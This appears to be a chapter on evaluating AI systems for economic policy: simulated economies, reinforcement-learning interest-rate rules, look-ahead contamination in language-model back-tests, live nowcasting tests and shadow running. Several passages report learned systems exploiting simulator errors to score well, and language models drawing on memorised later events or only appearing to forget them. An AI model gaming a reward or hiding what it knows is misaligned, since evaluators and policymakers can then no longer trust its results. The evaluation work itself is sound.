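A real central bank makes too few decisions for most experiments, but an evaluator can simulate thousands of decades. The evaluator can test two policy rules under the same random shocks, try policies that no government would risk, and repeat the experiment until chance hardly affects the average result. But the results describe only the simulated economy, and the evidence that they carry over to a real one is much weaker.

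### What an artificial economy contains

A rerun of history replays recorded shocks, while an artificial economy draws its own. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, describe the state of such an economy as a list that covers:

- overall conditions, such as prices, output, employment and public news;
- the position of each household, firm and bank, including its cash, its debts and what it expects to happen;
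- the rules under which they act, such as how markets set prices and what taxes people owe.

A policy change or an outside shock disturbs the simulated economy. The agents revise their expectations and decide what to buy, produce or lend. Markets combine those decisions into new prices and output, and the next period begins. Han and colleagues surveyed existing simulators and found that few had validated mechanisms or stayed aligned with real data.

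Some simulators contain no individual agents. Flak trained his artificial central bank in an economy made up of equations for demand, supply and inflation expectations, with random shocks. Each quarter, a neural network receives the state of the economy and sets an interest rate, with some random variation so that training covers different responses. The simulator draws new shocks, calculates inflation and output, and returns the negative of the loss as a reward. An episode lasts up to 500 quarters, or 125 years. The training algorithm then makes the network more likely to choose rates that led to better results than expected.

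Flak checked the method in a simplified economy whose best rule he could derive mathematically. After 10 million simulated quarters, the network's typical miss of the inflation target was 0.2% larger than the smallest possible, compared with 2.7% for a Taylor rule. This shows that the algorithm can find a good rule for a given economy, but it doesn't test whether that economy is realistic.

A simulator can also show how much a system depends on each piece of information. In the full version of his economy, Flak retrained the network with fewer inputs. Its loss rose by about a fifth without the natural interest rate and the current disturbance to inflation expectations. When he also removed the output gap, the loss was twice the original. A ministry could use such a test to decide which statistics a system needs most, provided the simulated economy resembles its own.

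### The AI Economist

The best-known early experiment of this kind came from the software company Salesforce. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a small world in which simulated workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, so some earn far more than others. Each learns by trial and error to balance income against effort. A simulated government, which learns at the same time, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every tax year and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

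The government's reward was total income multiplied by an index of equality, so a tax that reduces total income by 10% increases the reward if it raises the index by more than 11%. Training is difficult because the workers and the government each face a problem that changes as the other adapts. A version of the study published in Science Advances in 2022 reported that, in a single-period economy, the system found the tax policy that economic theory prescribes.

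The main rival was a formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. For the highest incomes, it gives a marginal tax rate of

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

where g is the value that society places on an extra dollar for top earners, a is higher when very large incomes are rarer, and e measures how strongly incomes respond to the share that people keep after tax. If g is 0, a is 1.5 and e is 0.25, the rate is 73%. If e is 0.5, it falls to 57%. The formula therefore depends heavily on an estimate of how people respond to taxes.

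The learned taxes scored 16% higher than the Saez taxes in the simulation. They had a higher top rate and gave larger net subsidies to low earners. They also performed well after the workers learned to game the system, for example by shifting income between tax years.

The advantage largely disappeared when paid participants played the game online. An AI-designed tax schedule achieved a trade-off between equality and productivity similar to that of the Saez taxes, though it did better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low earners. These experiments are a rare test of whether a policy from a simulated economy works with real people, although they tested it only in a game.

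The original comparison also gave the learned taxes an advantage, because the system trained in the same simulated world that was used to test it, and on the same score. The Saez formula summarises people's responses to taxes in a single elasticity and ignores how one worker's trading affects another's income. The simulation has no employers, banks or emigration, so setting taxes in a real country would be a very different problem for both methods.

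Tilbury (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Economic Policy*, asked whether reinforcement learning could remove the obstacles that had kept earlier simulations of interacting agents out of mainstream policy work. He identified four: the amount of computing required, the difficulty of representing agents, the difficulty of checking and explaining results, and random variation between runs. He concluded that learning could help only with representing agents, because programmers no longer have to write every behavioural rule. The learned behaviour still has to be compared with that of real people.

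### Nine ways to learn an interest-rate rule

Even inside a simulator, the evaluator has to separate skill from luck. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) compares nine learning methods in an economy fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. Linear equations predict next quarter's inflation, unemployment and output gap from this quarter's values and the interest rate. An episode lasts up to 80 quarters. The loss weights squared deviations from a 2% inflation target twice as heavily as those from a 4.5% unemployment target, and adds a small penalty for changing the rate.

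The best score went to one of the simplest methods, Q-learning. It divides the possible states of the economy into 1,512 boxes and keeps an estimate of the long-run reward for raising, holding or cutting the rate in each box. After every move, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.99 × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the current box, a is the move, r is the reward, s′ is the next box and a′ is the best move there. The estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next box.

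Q-learning's average score was −615 (closer to zero is better), with a standard deviation of 309.58 across test episodes. Wang and colleagues ran 100 to 200 episodes per method, so the last column gives a range, which is valid only if the episodes were independent.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation | Q-learning's lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −615 | 310 | – | – |
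| Deep Q-network | −681 | 438 | 66 | 1.2 to 1.7 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 | 68 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| Never change the rate | −715 | 409 | 100 | 2.0 to 2.8 |
| SARSA, another table-based method | −786 | 447 | 171 | 3.1 to 4.4 |

The standard deviation describes how much single episodes differ, so the average is much more precise than the standard deviation suggests. Even so, Q-learning's leads over the Taylor rule and the deep Q-network, which replaces the table with a neural network, both fall short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. Choosing the best of many methods after seeing the scores also tends to favor one that was lucky. Wang and colleagues write that Q-learning significantly outperformed the alternatives, but they also calculate that its lead over second place is negligible relative to the spread. The evidence that Q-learning beats SARSA is much stronger.

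This uncertainty would be easy to reduce. With about 260 episodes per method, a lead of 66 would reach two standard errors. Giving both methods the same shocks would also help, because a bad draw would lower both scores. If the scores then had a correlation of 0.8, the same lead would be 2.5 standard errors with only 100 episodes. The evaluator should also train each method several times, since a second training run could produce a different rule.

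Policy seems to matter little in this economy, which is a larger concern. Never changing the interest rate raises the average loss per quarter by only 4% compared with the Taylor rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that the environment may reward stability. Another possible reason is that they estimated the effect of interest rates from the rates the Fed set, without isolating policy shocks. This can hide part of the effect, and running more episodes would not correct it.

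### A simulated Federal Reserve committee

Other simulations reproduce the decision-makers instead of the economy. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) built language-model agents to represent members of the Fed's rate-setting committee. The agents receive economic information, discuss it and vote. The study simulates the July 2025 meeting and examines how political pressure might affect agreement among the members.

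Simulating the committee tests whether it behaves like the real one, and how its discussion and votes change with the conditions. It does not show whether the chosen interest rate was good, and neither does FedSight AI's match with the Fed's decisions. No simulated households or firms respond to the vote, so the simulation produces no inflation or unemployment figures from which to calculate a loss.

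An evaluator could connect such a committee to an artificial economy and let each vote affect the data for the next meeting. The evaluator could then compute a loss, but it would depend on the economy as well as the committee. If the loss was high, the evaluator would have to replace one part at a time to find the cause.

### Checking a simulator against the data

Developers often begin by comparing a simulator's moments (summary statistics such as averages, volatilities and correlations) with those of the real economy. These can match even when the simulator is wrong about the effects of policy. Suppose that half of each quarter's excess inflation survives into the next, while the central bank raises its rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation. Two different economies could produce this result. In economy A, 80% would survive without the bank's response, and each point of response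 lowers that share by 20 percentage points. In economy B, half survives whatever the bank does.

Given the same shocks, the two economies produce identical inflation under the current rule, so no record of inflation under that rule, however long, can distinguish them. But if the bank doubled its response to 3, the variance of inflation would fall by 22% in economy A and stay the same in economy B. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs evidence on the effects of policy, such as the responses to past policy shocks. Checking whether a simulator responds to a surprise rate rise as the real economy did is therefore a more relevant test than checking whether it matches volatility. Most measured shocks were brief, though, so this test is less informative about lasting changes.

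Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, checked a simulated US economy in several ways. Neural networks imitate how households in a government survey changed their spending and working hours. The model links those households to a firm, a bank and a government. The researchers trained the networks on data from 2014 to 2018, then tried 512 combinations of other settings to match national figures from 2015 to 2019. The table shows the average error in the simulated paths of output, consumption and other totals, relative to their normal variation:

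| Years tested | Error with initial settings | Error with chosen settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, runs used to choose the settings | 1.87 | 1.03 |
| 2015–2019, new random runs | 1.96 | 1.31 |
| 2020–2025 | 4.45 | 3.70 |

The second row shows that part of the apparent improvement came from fitting the random draws used in the search. The third row tests later years, and its error is 3.6 times as large as the first row's. Those years include the pandemic, which the simulator did not predict. Forecasts that restarted from each year's actual data were much more accurate in calmer years. For 2024, they came within 0.8% of actual output, consumption and capital.

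How accurate the simulated households appear depends on the measure. The simulated and observed distributions of consumption overlapped by 94.9% in the test years. But the simulator starts from each household's earlier consumption, so it can match the distribution without correctly predicting how households respond to events. On a scale where predicting the average change for everyone would score 1, the error was 0.88 for changes in individual consumption and 0.94 for changes in working hours. The networks therefore reduced squared error by only about 22% and 11% relative to that baseline. Errors for individuals can cancel out in national totals, but they would not if the simulator got every household's response to taxes wrong in the same way.

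Mi and colleagues also checked whether the simulator could reproduce the pandemic's economic effects when they reduced working hours. For 2020, they limited hours to 92% of what households had planned, then removed the limit for 2021. Output fell and then grew by 5.2%, close to the actual 6.1%. Consumption recovered by only 3.1%, compared with 8.5% in reality. This is evidence that the simulator can model how a known shock affects the economy, though the researchers chose the size of the shock themselves.

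For policy changes, they used matched seeds. A seed is the number that fixes a simulation's random draws. Two runs with the same seed, starting state and settings differ only because of the policy. The researchers compared a path of faster government borrowing with a reference path, then made the same comparison in their version of a life-cycle model published by Mark Gertler in 1999:

| Effect of faster early borrowing | Economic World Model | Gertler's model |
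|---|---|---|
| Consumption | +0.68% | +0.24% |
| Total investment | −2.19% | −1.95% |
| Productive capital | No change | −1.48% |
| Output | +0.10% | −0.49% |

Both models predict more consumption and less investment at first, but they disagree about whether output rises or falls. Matched seeds rule out chance as the explanation but cannot show which model is right, as Mi and colleagues acknowledge, because nobody observed the US economy on the alternative borrowing path. Comparing one model with another is also weaker evidence than a match with the measured effects of real policy.

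Simulators made of language-model agents need another check, because the agents may simply follow information that gives away the result. Niu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models*, studied five small stock markets, each with ten simulated traders, over 51 trading days in 2023. In some runs, they announced a price level at the start of each day. It was either that day's actual closing level or its mirror image, which fell when the real price rose. They scored each simulated path from 0 to 1 for how close it came to its target and how well it matched the order of highs and lows:

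| Path | Target | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Traders without an announced level | Real prices | 0.61 |
| A constant line | Real prices | 0.61 |
| A straight line from first to last price | Real prices | 0.82 |
| Traders told the real level | Real prices | 0.92 |
| Traders told the mirrored level | Mirrored prices | 0.88 |

The traders followed an invented history almost as well as the real one. Without an announcement, they did no better than a flat line. An evaluator who saw only the 0.92 figure might have concluded that the market reproduced real price formation. The result also depended on the mix of traders. When all of them relied on past price patterns, the average score for following an announced path dropped to 0.36.

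Niu and colleagues then asked whether news helped the traders favour the real path over the mirrored one. The difference between the two scores rose from 0.034 to 0.049 when they added news, a small change across only five markets. Both scores fell, because the news competed with the announced level. The experiment used one simulator and one language model, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but the mirrored path is useful for policy tests. If simulated households behave the same way after a tax cut and an equal tax rise, a close match to past consumption is no reason to trust the simulation's predictions about taxes.

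### How an optimiser exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator can be accurate for ordinary policies and still fail as a training ground. An optimiser tries many policies and keeps those with the highest reward, including any that benefit from a mistake in the equations. Suppose that inflation is 2 points above target and output is normal. In the simulator, each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 and output by 0.25. In the real economy, the two effects are the other way round. The loss is the sum of the squared gaps:

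| Rise in the interest rate | Loss in the simulator | Loss in the real economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.6 points | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 3.2 points | 0.8 | 4.0 |

The optimiser chooses a rise of 3.2 points, the best policy in the simulator. In reality, this rise is no better than doing nothing, and the more cautious rise is the best available policy. A more powerful optimiser would find the 3.2-point rise faster and more reliably.

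The error in a simulated score has two parts:

simulated average − true expected loss = sampling error + model error

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 100 episodes give Q-learning's average score a standard error of 31, and a million would reduce it to 0.3. Adding runs doesn't reduce model error, so in the example above it would only make the evaluator more confident that the loss is 0.8.

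Learned systems have exploited simulators. In the Bundesbank experiment with learned rules for the Fed, for example, rate cuts in a slump lowered inflation in the fitted economy. An early version of Flak's central bank kept inflation above its target to guard against a deflationary spiral, which could start in his simulated economy once interest rates reached zero. Flak considered this unrealistic, although economists have made a similar argument for a higher inflation target. He changed the simulator so that expectations stayed steadier when inflation was low. Such repairs can be sensible, but they let the designer's idea of reasonable policy shape the test. An evaluator should therefore ask for a record of each repair and the behaviour that prompted it.

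The simulated workers in *The AI Economist* exploited the tax rules by shifting income between years, as real taxpayers do. Finding such a loophole is useful because it would remain after a government adopted the rules. But a policy's gains can also come from a flaw in the simulator's equations, which would not exist in a real economy. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to trace where the gains come from and check that source against real evidence.

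In a planning experiment by Mi and colleagues, a language model proposed tax policies, tried them in a simulated economy and chose among them. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher than when the same model chose without the simulator, and 10.29% higher in a version with an epidemic. Because the simulator used for planning also produced these figures, they show that the model can use it to find policies that score better in the simulation, but they are not estimates of the policies' effects in the United States.

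Most of the gain came from people working longer hours. The chosen policies generally lowered income taxes, and total hours rose by 13% without the epidemic and 15% with it. However, the household networks had predicted changes in working hours less accurately than any other outcome. Mi and colleagues note that their household comparisons do not identify causal effects, so the networks could have learned patterns that would not hold after a tax cut. The networks' behaviour also stays fixed after training on the 2014–2018 data, so the Lucas critique still applies. Before relying on the 10.29% gain, an evaluator would want to replace the simulated response of hours with estimates from real tax reforms and see how much of the gain remained.

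The results depend on the goal as well as the simulator. When told to maximise total welfare instead of GDP, the language model chose higher income taxes. Simulated welfare in the final year was 34% higher than without the simulator, while GDP was 11% lower.

### Rival models and worst cases

Any single model may be wrong, so an evaluator can test a policy in several that are wrong in different ways. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1999) took rules that performed well in one of four models of the US economy and tested them in the other three. Simple rules that adjusted the existing interest rate in response to inflation and the output gap did well in all four. More complicated rules could do slightly better in the model they were tuned for, but they typically did worse than simple ones in the others.

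A neural network is an extreme case of a complicated rule, so its designers should expect the same problem. Evaluators can test it in any simulator that supplies the inputs it needs. The invented losses below show why they should look at more than the average:

| Rule | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 1.0 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
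| Simple rule | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| No response | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The learned rule has the lowest average loss, but in model 3 it does worse than not responding at all. The simple rule never comes close to doing that badly. If the evaluator considers models 1 and 2 equally likely, the learned rule has the lower expected loss as long as the probability of model 3 is below 39%. An evaluator who cannot justify probabilities for the models may prefer the rule whose worst loss across them is smallest.

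One very pessimistic model can decide the result of a worst-case evaluation. Suppose the evaluator adds a model of a severe banking crisis in which every rule has a loss of about 20. The worst-case ranking would then depend only on tiny differences between the rules in that model. The evaluator can reduce this problem by measuring the gap between each rule's loss and the minimum loss in each model, then ranking the rules by their largest gap. If the best of the three rules in the table sets the minimum for each model, the largest gap is 2.1 for the learned rule and 1.4 for the simple one.

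Developers can build some of this variety into training. Flak describes domain randomisation, in which the simulator draws new economic settings at the start of each episode. The system learns to do well on average across them, so it could still end up like the learned rule in the table. He also describes adversarial training, in which a second agent is rewarded for disturbing the economy or the data in ways that hurt the policy-maker. This puts more weight on bad cases, but only those the second agent can create. The evaluator should keep at least one model out of training, or the final test will only repeat what the system has practised.

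The models also need to differ in the assumptions that matter. All four models used by Levin, Wieland and Williams assume that people form expectations rationally, with knowledge of how policy works. In such models, a central bank that moves its rate gradually can have a large immediate effect, because people expect further moves. In Flak's economy, people base their expectations mainly on past inflation. A gradual version of the Taylor rule had a 29% higher loss there than the ordinary one, and when he made expectations more sensitive to missed targets, 34% of the gradual rule's episodes ended in an inflationary or deflationary spiral. Levin and Williams found a similar problem in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models* (2003), which included models of both kinds. They found a rule that worked in all of them if the central bank cared substantially about both inflation and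 output, but not if it cared only about inflation.

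## Past episodes that the system may already know

Testing a language model on real history avoids the inaccuracies found in every simulated economy, but the model's training text may describe what happened. In a *back-test*, an evaluator gives the system the data from a past date and treats its answer as if it had been deciding then. Suppose a model receives the figures available in March 2021 and recommends an early rise in interest rates. The recommendation looks shrewd because forecasters at the time expected inflation to rise only modestly. But the model's training text includes many accounts of the inflation that followed, which may explain the recommendation. In the same way, it may recommend a deep rate cut for the summer of 2008 because its training text describes the failure of Lehman Brothers that September.

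*Look-ahead contamination* occurs when a system is tested on a past episode after being trained on information about later events. Restricting the inputs to information available at the time doesn't remove the problem, because the later information is already in the model's weights. An evaluator can retrain a small network, such as the learned rules for the Fed in the Bundesbank study, on data that end in 2007. Few evaluators could afford to do the same with a large language model.

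### What language models recall

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023, for past economic figures. The questions named only the series and the date, so the model had nothing to forecast from. The table shows its average miss in percentage points:

| Series | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
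|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 10-year Treasury yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |

For GDP and inflation, the researchers asked for the first published estimate, so the model had memorised even figures that statisticians later revised. The second column covers only 17 months, or six quarters for GDP, but its errors are six to ten times as large.

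A model that can recite a figure might still not use it in a forecast. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a language model's predictions draw on later knowledge, using events that nobody could have foreseen. They gave the model transcripts of companies' calls with investors from September to November 2019 and asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020. It mentioned COVID-19, a term that did not exist when the calls took place, in 6.8% of its answers. They also asked it to pick the winners of US House elections decided by margins of 0.5% to 2% from the candidates' biographies, and it was right 70–80% of the time. Tests like these can prove contamination but cannot rule it out, because a model may use later knowledge without mentioning it.

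A newer test measures how much of a model's accuracy comes from memory. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, treat a contaminated forecast as

forecast = genuine forecast + L × surprise

where the surprise is the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted and L is the strength of the memory. If the genuine forecast for inflation is 2%, the outcome is 5% and L is 0.5, the model will forecast 3.5%.

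L cannot be observed, so the researchers estimate it with a separate question. One example in their slides, *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, is whether Kodak's share price rose or fell on 29 July 2020. The model can also answer "unknown". The more probability it puts on "up" or "down", the more likely it is to be recalling the result. The researchers then test whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is stronger. For forecasts of share returns based on news, an increase of one standard deviation in the recall measure strengthened the link between forecast and outcome by about 32%, according to a discussant's slides (*Discussion*). For events after the training cut-off, recall made no significant difference.

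An evaluator could adapt this test to monetary policy by giving the model only the date of a Fed meeting and asking whether the Fed raised, held or cut its rate. The model's advice should not be markedly better for the meetings it recalls than for those it doesn't. But a model is likely to recall every famous crisis, which leaves few unrecalled crises for comparison.

### Good and bad answers are both ambiguous

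Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu also prove that one cannot infer from a contaminated model's outputs what it would have forecast without the later information. In the March 2021 example, a model that recommends raising rates may have judged the situation well or may be recalling what happened later. If it recommends holding rates, it may have judged the situation poorly or imitated the mistaken consensus of early 2021, which its training text also describes.

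The proof allows a model to use its memory in any way. An evaluator who could justify a limit on that use would learn something from a back-test, but the justification would have to come from something other than the model's outputs.

### Instructions, masks and dated models

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use nothing from after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in various quarters would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction apparently did not stop it from using later information. For quarters after its real training cut-off, accuracy was 40%, though on at most six observations. Even if the instruction had lowered accuracy, the model might still have had the information and answered as if it did not. Further training to make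 a model forget has the same flaw, since it may only teach the model to withhold the information.

Another approach is to mask the names and dates in the inputs. In one test, Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed every name, number, place and date from an earnings call by the furniture company Ethan Allen. GPT-4o still identified the company, the quarter and the year from remarks about production delays and a change in tax law. Sarkar and Vafa found that a model could identify the company from 70% of call segments with its name removed.

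Economic history is probably even harder to disguise, because there are so few countries and crises. Given a day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal without the date, GPT-4o named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47%. Even without headlines, an unemployment rate that jumps from under 4% to almost 15% in a few months identifies the US economy in 2020. An evaluator could blur the numbers and leave out events such as bank failures, but a good policy-maker would need that information. If the model then decided badly, the missing information might be the reason. And even if the model failed to name the episode, it might still recognise a banking crisis and recall how such crises end.

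A model trained only on text written before an episode cannot have learned how it turned out. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, one for each yearly cut-off from 2013 to 2024. The 2020 model could be tested on the inflation of 2021 without hindsight, but none of the twelve could be tested this way on the 2008 financial crisis, because the earliest cut-off is 2013. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained on text from 1976 to 1995, which predates the crisis, but the model would lack the 13 years of background that every official had. The narrow window is also meant to keep changes in the meaning of words from confusing the model. "Running a program", for example, once meant organising an event.

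The main weakness of these models is their small size. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (word fragments), far less than the leading commercial models. A central bank that wants advice from a leading model would learn little about that model by studying the decisions of a much smaller one. Sarkar and Vafa add that old text can reveal later events if someone selected it with hindsight. For example, a model trained on an archive that covers only banks that survived 2008 would learn which banks were safe, even if every article dates from 2007.

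The remaining option is to use episodes after the training cut-off, which gives a clean test if the cut-off is accurate. For a prediction test to be valid, *Large Language Models* (2024) requires a guarantee about what the training data contain. The system must also have no access to later news, since it could use web search to look up what happened.

Few episodes are recent enough to be absent from the system's training data, and researchers often use them only as a secondary check. If a system scores high on old data and similarly on a few recent cases, they conclude that memorisation did not affect the result. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that this comparison can easily miss a large effect of memorisation when there are few recent cases. They argue that the recent cases should be the main test if there are enough of them, and that otherwise the comparison is inconclusive.

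### FedSight AI's score on Federal Reserve meetings

The best of three versions of FedSight AI, the simulated committee described at the start, matched the Fed's decisions at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024 (93.75%). It got the direction right every time and missed the size of one change by a quarter point. The other two versions each matched 14 decisions.

The agents ran on GPT-4o, but Hou and colleagues do not name the version. If its training data ended in October 2023, as it did for the version that Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested, six of the 16 meetings fall inside the training period, including all four rate rises. The other ten were seven holds and three cuts. Always predicting a hold would have been right seven times, and FedSight AI was right at least nine times. Memory therefore cannot explain the whole result if that cut-off applies, but ten meetings is a small sample, and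 it contains no rises. FedSight AI also predicted all eight meetings of 2018 correctly, but this is weak evidence because those meetings fall well inside the training period.

Hou and colleagues recognise the risk of leakage but do not test for it. They argue that the agents reasoned from data available two days before each meeting, and that the agents outperformed models relying only on what they had learned in training. But those data may also have helped the agents recall the decision. A simple check would be to ask the same model for each decision given only the date, then report the scores separately for meetings before and after its training cut-off.

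One of FedSight AI's agents read the odds of a rate change implied by futures prices, and traders usually have a good idea of what the Fed will do two days later. Hou and colleagues give no score for simply following those odds, so nobody can tell how much the agents' debate added. They compare FedSight AI with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, which scored 62.5%, and with a linear regression, which scored 31.25%, less than always predicting a hold would have scored.

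Even without contamination, a perfect score would show only that the system agrees with the Fed, not that its judgement is good. An evaluator can test the two separately by asking the system before each meeting what the committee will do and, in a separate run, what it should do. Where the two answers match, the system's record is no better or worse than the Fed's. Only answers that differ can show whether the system's judgement is better, and a system designed to imitate the committee will give few of them.

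### A live test of economic estimates

A system cannot have learned an answer in training if the answer does not exist yet. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this principle in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* to build LiveMacroEval, a test of *nowcasts*, which are estimates of a figure for the current or latest period before its official release. Four language-model agents with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3) estimated sixteen US indicators every hour from the last week of the month in question until the release. Zhao and colleagues describe the evaluation as lasting six months. It covered figures for November 2025 to March 2026, which were released from December to early May.

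The main comparison is with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional forecasters. The score weights each indicator by how strongly US share prices have reacted to surprises in it. Between 2010 and 2025, a typical upward surprise in consumer prices lowered share prices by about 0.11% around the release, while one in existing home sales moved them by less than 0.01%. Zhao and colleagues translate each agent's departure from the consensus into a predicted move in share prices, then calculate

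score = (C − M) / (C + M)

where M is the sum of the agent's squared errors in predicting those moves and C is the same sum for the consensus, which implies no move at all. Zero is a tie with the professionals, and a positive score beats them.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie. Qwen3-235B scored −0.028 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 −0.029. The smaller Qwen3-80B, at −0.122, did about as well as a simple statistical forecast based only on each indicator's own past (−0.118). The next table divides the scores among the indicators, in thousandths of a point:

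| Indicator | Average of four agents | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP | −1.7 | +1.6 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Industrial production | +0.4 | +0.8 (GPT-5) |
| Durable goods orders | −0.9 | −0.3 (Qwen3-80B) |
| Manufacturing survey | +1.2 | +9.3 (GPT-5) |
| Consumer prices (CPI) | −22.8 | +8.8 (GPT-5) |
| PCE prices, the Fed's target measure | −7.5 | +0.9 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Producer prices | −0.1 | +2.8 (GPT-5) |
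| Real consumer spending | −0.2 | +1.1 (GPT-5) |
| Retail sales | −7.7 | −2.0 (GPT-5) |
| Services survey | −1.1 | +0.4 (Qwen3-80B) |
| Payrolls | −1.3 | +0.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Unemployment rate | −1.7 | 0.0 (GPT-5) |
| Building permits | +0.7 | +1.9 (GPT-5) |
| Housing starts | −2.1 | −0.3 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| New home sales | −0.2 | +6.0 (Qwen3-235B) |
| Existing home sales | +1.1 | +2.0 (Qwen3-80B) |

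The last column makes the agents look better than they are because it shows the best agent for each indicator, chosen after the results were known. On average, the agents beat the professionals on only four of the sixteen indicators. Consumer prices, retail sales and PCE prices account for 87% of their shortfall, so they were weakest on inflation, which matters most to a central bank.

The four agents also tended to miss sudden changes. Retail sales rose by 1.7% in March 2026, compared with a consensus forecast of 1.4% and agent forecasts of between 0.4% and 0.6%. Higher energy prices pushed annual inflation to 3.3% that month, but Qwen3-80B's estimate never rose above 2.7%.

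The comparison with the Fed's regional banks uses simulated bets. Every hour, the simulation staked $1 on each forecaster's current estimate, at prices from the prediction market Polymarket. On GDP, all four agents made money and three beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's nowcast did best. On consumer prices, the Cleveland Fed's nowcast returned 91.5% and the consensus 44.2%, while the agents' returns ranged from −72% to 11.2%. On unemployment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, and GPT-5 lost money but finished ahead of the Chicago Fed. The other two agents and the consensus lost every bet.

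These results are less firm than the number of bets suggests. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on GDP in the March window alone, but the GDP comparison depends on a single release, and the other two comparisons depend on two each. Zhao and colleagues name the limited number of releases as a main limitation of the study. Important figures come out only monthly or quarterly, and adding older releases would bring back contamination.

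The agents could have searched the web for professional forecasts and copied them, so Zhao and colleagues looked for signs of this. The agents' estimates did not converge on the consensus as a release approached, and GPT-5's large revisions did not cluster around the Fed banks' updates. But the live design was essential, because when GPT-5 kept estimating three of the indicators after their release, it switched to the official figures within a day.

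The same group tested two other designs in July and August 2026, both based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team of agents, with one doing the research and another checking it, scored +0.020, compared with −0.080 for a single agent. The team stayed closer to the consensus and got the direction of surprises right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single agent. How developers organise a model can therefore matter as much as which model they use, although the test was short, covering only two months of releases.

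### Forecasting skill and decision skill

Besides a nowcast of this month's inflation, a central bank needs forecasts for the next year or two and an estimate of what changing its interest rate would do. LiveMacroEval doesn't test either of these. Its weights also suit investors better than a central bank. The unemployment rate gets only 0.57% of the total weight, although employment is half of the Fed's mandate.

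A better forecaster can make worse decisions. In the earlier worked example, inflation is heading for 1 point above target and unemployment is on target. Each one-point rise in the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points and raises unemployment by 0.5 points. Suppose system A forecasts this perfectly but leaves the rate alone, for a loss of 1. System B forecasts excess inflation of only 0.6 points and raises the rate by 0.6 points, the right response to its own forecast. Inflation ends up 0.7 points above target and unemployment 0.3 points too high, so B's loss is 0.58, lower than A's, even though a forecasting contest would rank A first.

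### Shadow running

Evaluators can extend the live approach from forecasts to decisions. In *shadow running*, the system makes a decision before every meeting of the real committee, but the committee stays in charge. For each meeting, the operators deposit a time-stamped record with an outside body before anyone knows the outcome. It should contain:

- the version of the system, its instructions and all its inputs;
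- the interest rate it would set (with the probability of each option, if it chooses at random);
- its forecasts of inflation and unemployment under that rate, and under each of the other rates the committee might choose;
- the loss function, including the weight on unemployment, which stays fixed for the whole trial.

Advance registration prevents developers from deceiving others or themselves by running twenty versions and presenting the luckiest one as their system, or by changing the weight on unemployment once they see which goal the system missed. Operators should also withhold the system's recommendations from the committee, because the recommendations may otherwise influence the decisions they will be compared with.

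Once the committee has chosen a rate, the evaluator can use the record to score the system's forecast under that rate against what happens. The evaluator can also check whether each decision followed from the system's own forecasts, whether the decision changes when the operators repeat the run, and how the system handles the incomplete data of a real meeting. Where the system disagrees with the committee, the evaluator can test both choices against independent forecasts.

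Nobody knows what would have happened under the system's rate, because nobody carried out its decision. Suppose that the committee holds its rate and the system would have raised it by half a point. A year later, inflation is 1.2 points above target and unemployment is on target, so the loss is 1.44. If policy has the same effects as in the worked example, the system's choice would have cut the loss to 0.97. If the effect on inflation is only 0.1, the loss would have been 1.39, hardly any better. The shadow record cannot show which figure is right, so the evaluator has to take the effect from past policy shocks, all of which date from human control.

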